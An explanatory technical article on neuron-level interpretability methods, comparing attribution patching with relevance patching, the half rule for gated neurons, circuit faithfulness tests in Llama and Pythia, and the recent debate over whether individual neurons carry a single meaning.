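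Activation patching needs a separate run for every unit. Attribution patching approximates all of these runs with one backward pass:

score = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n,

where n(x) and n(x′) are the unit's activations on the two prompts and L is the output to explain. If n(x′) is zero, the size of this score is the NeuronMCT score.

The approximation can fail badly in deep transformers. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested it on 100 pairs of prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 Large, its scores for MLP outputs had a correlation of only 0.006 with the results of activation patching. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), raised the correlation to 0.956.

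### How relevance patching works

RelP keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In a ReLU network, LRP's epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. A transformer contains other operations, and RelP changes the backward pass through each of them:

| Operation | Formula | Change in the backward pass |
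|---|---|---|
| Attention | Σₖ Aₖ·vₖ | Treat the attention weights Aₖ as constants |
| Normalization | xᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε) | Treat the denominator as a constant |
| SiLU activation function | z·σ(z) | Treat σ(z) as a constant |
| Product of two activations | u·w | Halve the gradient of each factor |

In the attention formula, vₖ is what the layer reads from token k, and Aₖ is the weight it gives that token. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Its factor σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1, so freezing it is like fixing a ReLU as on or off.

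The benefit of freezing is clearest in normalization, which rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard size. Doubling the whole list leaves the result almost unchanged, so the ordinary gradient gives the list as a whole almost no credit. Freezing the denominator, or treating it as a constant, makes the step linear, so all the credit passes through.

For a single prompt, the calculation has three steps:

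1. Run the model and record the activations, attention weights, denominators and gates.
2. Run a backward pass from the chosen output, applying the changes in the table.
3. Multiply each neuron's activation by the signal that reaches it.

The forward pass and the output stay the same. RelP freezes one factor inside every neuron and uses the result to compute scores, whereas the pathway gradient freezes whole neurons that have already received low scores.

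### The half rule

The last row of the table, the half rule, corrects the doubling that Mehri and colleagues found in products of activations. For f = x·y, gradient times input credits each factor with xy, and halving each gradient reduces this credit to xy/2. With a zero baseline, xy/2 is each factor's Shapley value, because a factor contributes 0 when added first and xy when added second.

Many recent language models have a product in every MLP neuron. Such a gated neuron computes

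h = g·σ(g)·u,

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the token's residual stream. If g is 2 and u is 3, then σ(g) is about 0.88 and h is about 5.28. With σ(g) frozen, gradient times input credits g and u with 5.28 each, while the half rule gives each 2.64. Arora and colleagues prove that the half rule makes the scores add up correctly from layer to layer. Without it, credit doubles each time it passes back through a gated MLP, so a route through three of them would receive eight times its share.

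The proof assumes a zero baseline, but researchers often use a second prompt as the baseline. Suppose x·y is 1·1 on the baseline prompt and 2·3 on the original prompt, a change of 5. The half rule gives x a score of 1 × 3/2 = 1.5 and y a score of 2 × 2/2 = 2, for a total of 3.5. The Shapley values are 2 and 3, which add up to the full change of 5.

The half rule also doesn't help when an interaction comes from a threshold instead of a product. In the small network, RelP equals gradient times input and gives the features scores of (2, 2, 0.2). It still counts the joint effect of x1 and x2 twice, because that effect comes from the bias of h1. But it correctly scores the neurons h1 and h2 at 2 and 0.2.

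### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual neurons in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". The measured output, m, was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They averaged each neuron's score over 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, kept the top-scoring neurons as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs.

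The test replaces the activations of some neurons with their averages over a dataset. Write m(C) for the output when only the circuit's neurons keep their own activations, m(rest) when only the other neurons do, m(none) when none do, and m(all) for the unaltered model. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

circuit completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)].

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0. Circuit completeness is unrelated to the completeness property of attribution methods, which requires attribution scores to sum to the output.

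In the small network, with zeros in place of averages, the circuit containing only h1 has a faithfulness of 2/2.2 = 0.91 and a circuit completeness of 0.2/2.2 = 0.09. Circuit completeness can be used to find backups that don't affect faithfulness. For example, if the output is min(1, n1 + n2) and both neurons output 1, a circuit containing only n1 has a faithfulness of 1. Its circuit completeness is also 1, the worst possible value, because n2 produces the full output without n1.

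Scoring the neurons' activations was one of two choices that made the circuits in Llama small. Earlier comparisons scored the MLP's outputs, which are weighted sums of all its neurons' activations, and needed circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, encourages the model to align concepts with single neurons. No such function acts on the individual numbers in the output.

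The other choice was the scoring method. With integrated gradients (IG), neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than the features learned by sparse autoencoders. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for IG. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, neurons were also competitive with autoencoder features.

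These results contrast with those of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues for Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, where about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The difference may come from both the model and which units they counted as neurons. Because an autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly, a circuit of its features may have to include the reconstruction error as an extra unit, which a circuit of neurons does not need.

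RelP's advantage is smaller for larger units. On a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLPs, RelP and a version of attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08.

The 200 neurons are also just part of the mechanism. The test replaces only the activations of MLP neurons, so all the attention layers keep running. These layers carry the information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

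### From Dallas to Austin

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked for intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model presumably has to infer first that Dallas is in Texas. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens.

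The researchers picked 23 neurons whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

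One "say a capital" neuron had a similar role across 50 such questions. In most of them, changing its activation was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state. This result supports the neuron's description better than a high score alone could, because changing a neuron that was only correlated with the answer wouldn't have this effect.

The case is less conclusive about the whole circuit, because people chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions and the researchers chose a separate multiplier for each group. A useful control would be to apply the same multipliers to groups of equally high-scoring neurons from the other 234 and count how often the answer changed in a way that had a plausible explanation.

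### Do circuits stay the same?

A circuit for a task should contain many of the same neurons from one example to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. They then measured how much of it consisted of units that appeared in at least half of the task's circuits:

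| Units | Reuse with IG | Reuse with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The figures are medians. Neuron circuits were more task-specific than circuits of heads or whole MLPs. Switching off a task's own neuron circuit damaged that task far more than switching off another task's did, but for heads and whole MLPs it made little difference which task's circuit was switched off. So heads and MLPs recur because they matter for nearly everything, while most high-scoring neurons matter only for particular examples.

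This contradicts the 200-neuron result less than it seems to. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so the top 10% contains at least 22,900, most of which may have little effect. Reuse stayed low when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%, but that is still more than 2,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues also used sentences built from a few templates, which should make the same neurons recur. Switching off the few neurons that did recur in the larger study usually hurt accuracy much more than switching off equally many random neurons.

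The neuron circuits that two scoring methods, IG and RelP, found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.16, where 0 means no neurons in common and 1 means identical circuits. Both sets of neurons could matter if the model has redundant mechanisms, but a researcher who uses just one method could easily mistake its circuit for the only one.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, dealt with this by treating RelP scores as hypotheses. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia models, using sentences such as "The key to the cabinet". They ranked the neurons by RelP score, then tested whether the top ones were necessary and sufficient. A set of neurons is necessary if replacing its activations with their averages removes the preference for the correct verb, and sufficient if copying its activations from "The keys to the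 cabinet" moves the model's preference from "is" to "are". In Pythia-1b, 18 neurons and one attention head were enough to capture the main route by which the subject determines the verb. The circuit also worked for other sentence patterns and for sentences from Wikipedia.

Pythia-1b's circuit for agreement changed during training even though its behaviour hardly did. The model got 99.0% of the test pairs correct after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end, after 143,000. Early on, two attention heads controlled agreement, but later a different head did. The set of neurons needed for at least half of the effect also became much smaller, although many of the same neurons remained in it.

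### Does a neuron have one meaning?

The case for selecting neurons is stronger if each one responds to related things. For years, the common view was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and cited a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons.

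In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because a gated neuron can have a different role for each sign. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable in 2023.

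Cammarata thinks that many neurons that seem to detect a mixture of features do so because of how they grew during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now attributes the cat and car neuron's response to something simpler, a V shape that cats and cars share.

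The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function for a neuron. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages. Cammarata acknowledges this and describes the essay as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch.

Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judging what belongs together. It tested whether another model could predict the behaviour of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from short written descriptions. Using these descriptions, the model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so a harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the damage from removing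 the neuron, relative to the most the test could reverse. Most neurons had one dominant role, but some were polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama helps the model produce "John" both when a prompt is about the writer of one of the Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron therefore looks like a mixture of concepts when judged by its inputs, although its output has one clear meaning.

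In a circuit, the neuron can be labeled "say John", but attributing its activation to the input requires tracing it back to the words that caused it. On any one prompt, those words should still be related, because a prompt about the Gospels is unlikely to also mention a password cracker.

A model may still be hard to understand as a whole even if each of its neurons has a clear meaning. Tigges and colleagues set to zero the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert MLPs that the model selects separately for each token, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This supports zero as an approximate baseline for those neurons, even though they rarely output exactly zero. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% increase in error in 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell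 from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

The recent studies weaken the claim that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but these studies come mainly from two companies, and the 90% estimate still needs an independent test. Even a neuron with one clear meaning doesn't necessarily detect an interaction between input features, since it may only add up the evidence for its concept.

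Single neurons are already useful for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but better than keyword search. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour was about as effective as using trained methods.

### What frozen attention leaves out

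RelP freezes each attention weight instead of applying the half rule to the product of the weight and the value it multiplies. All the credit therefore goes to the token that the layer reads from, and none to the tokens that directed attention there. The transformer maps of Mehri and colleagues have the same limitation.

Suppose an attention head reads the value 4 from token v if another token, s, is present, and otherwise attends to a token with the value 0. The output is 4 if both v and s are present and 0 otherwise. The four-term interaction test gives 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4, so the whole output comes from the interaction between v and s, and each has a Shapley value of 2. RelP assigns 4 to v and 0 to s. These scores still sum to the output, so checking the sum doesn't reveal that RelP missed the contribution of s.

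The effect of freezing the attention weights depends on the task. In subject-verb agreement, the head may attend to the subject whether it is singular or plural, and only the value it reads has to change. In the sentence about John and Mary, the model must work out which name to copy, so choosing where to attend is a large part of the task. Freezing the weights could hide neurons that influence this choice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found smaller improvements for attention outputs than for MLP outputs, and suggested that attention needs more careful rules.

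Interventions on the original model can reveal some effects that the scores miss, because the attention weights can change. Yao and colleagues found their attention heads this way, by replacing the output of each head. But when researchers use RelP to choose which neurons to test, they may never test a neuron that acts mainly by directing attention.

Interventions can also measure how two groups of neurons in a circuit interact. This takes four runs: with both groups active, only the first, only the second, and neither. Arora and colleagues altered the groups in the Dallas circuit one at a time. This shows that most of the groups affect the answer, but it doesn't show whether "Texas" and "say a capital" interact.
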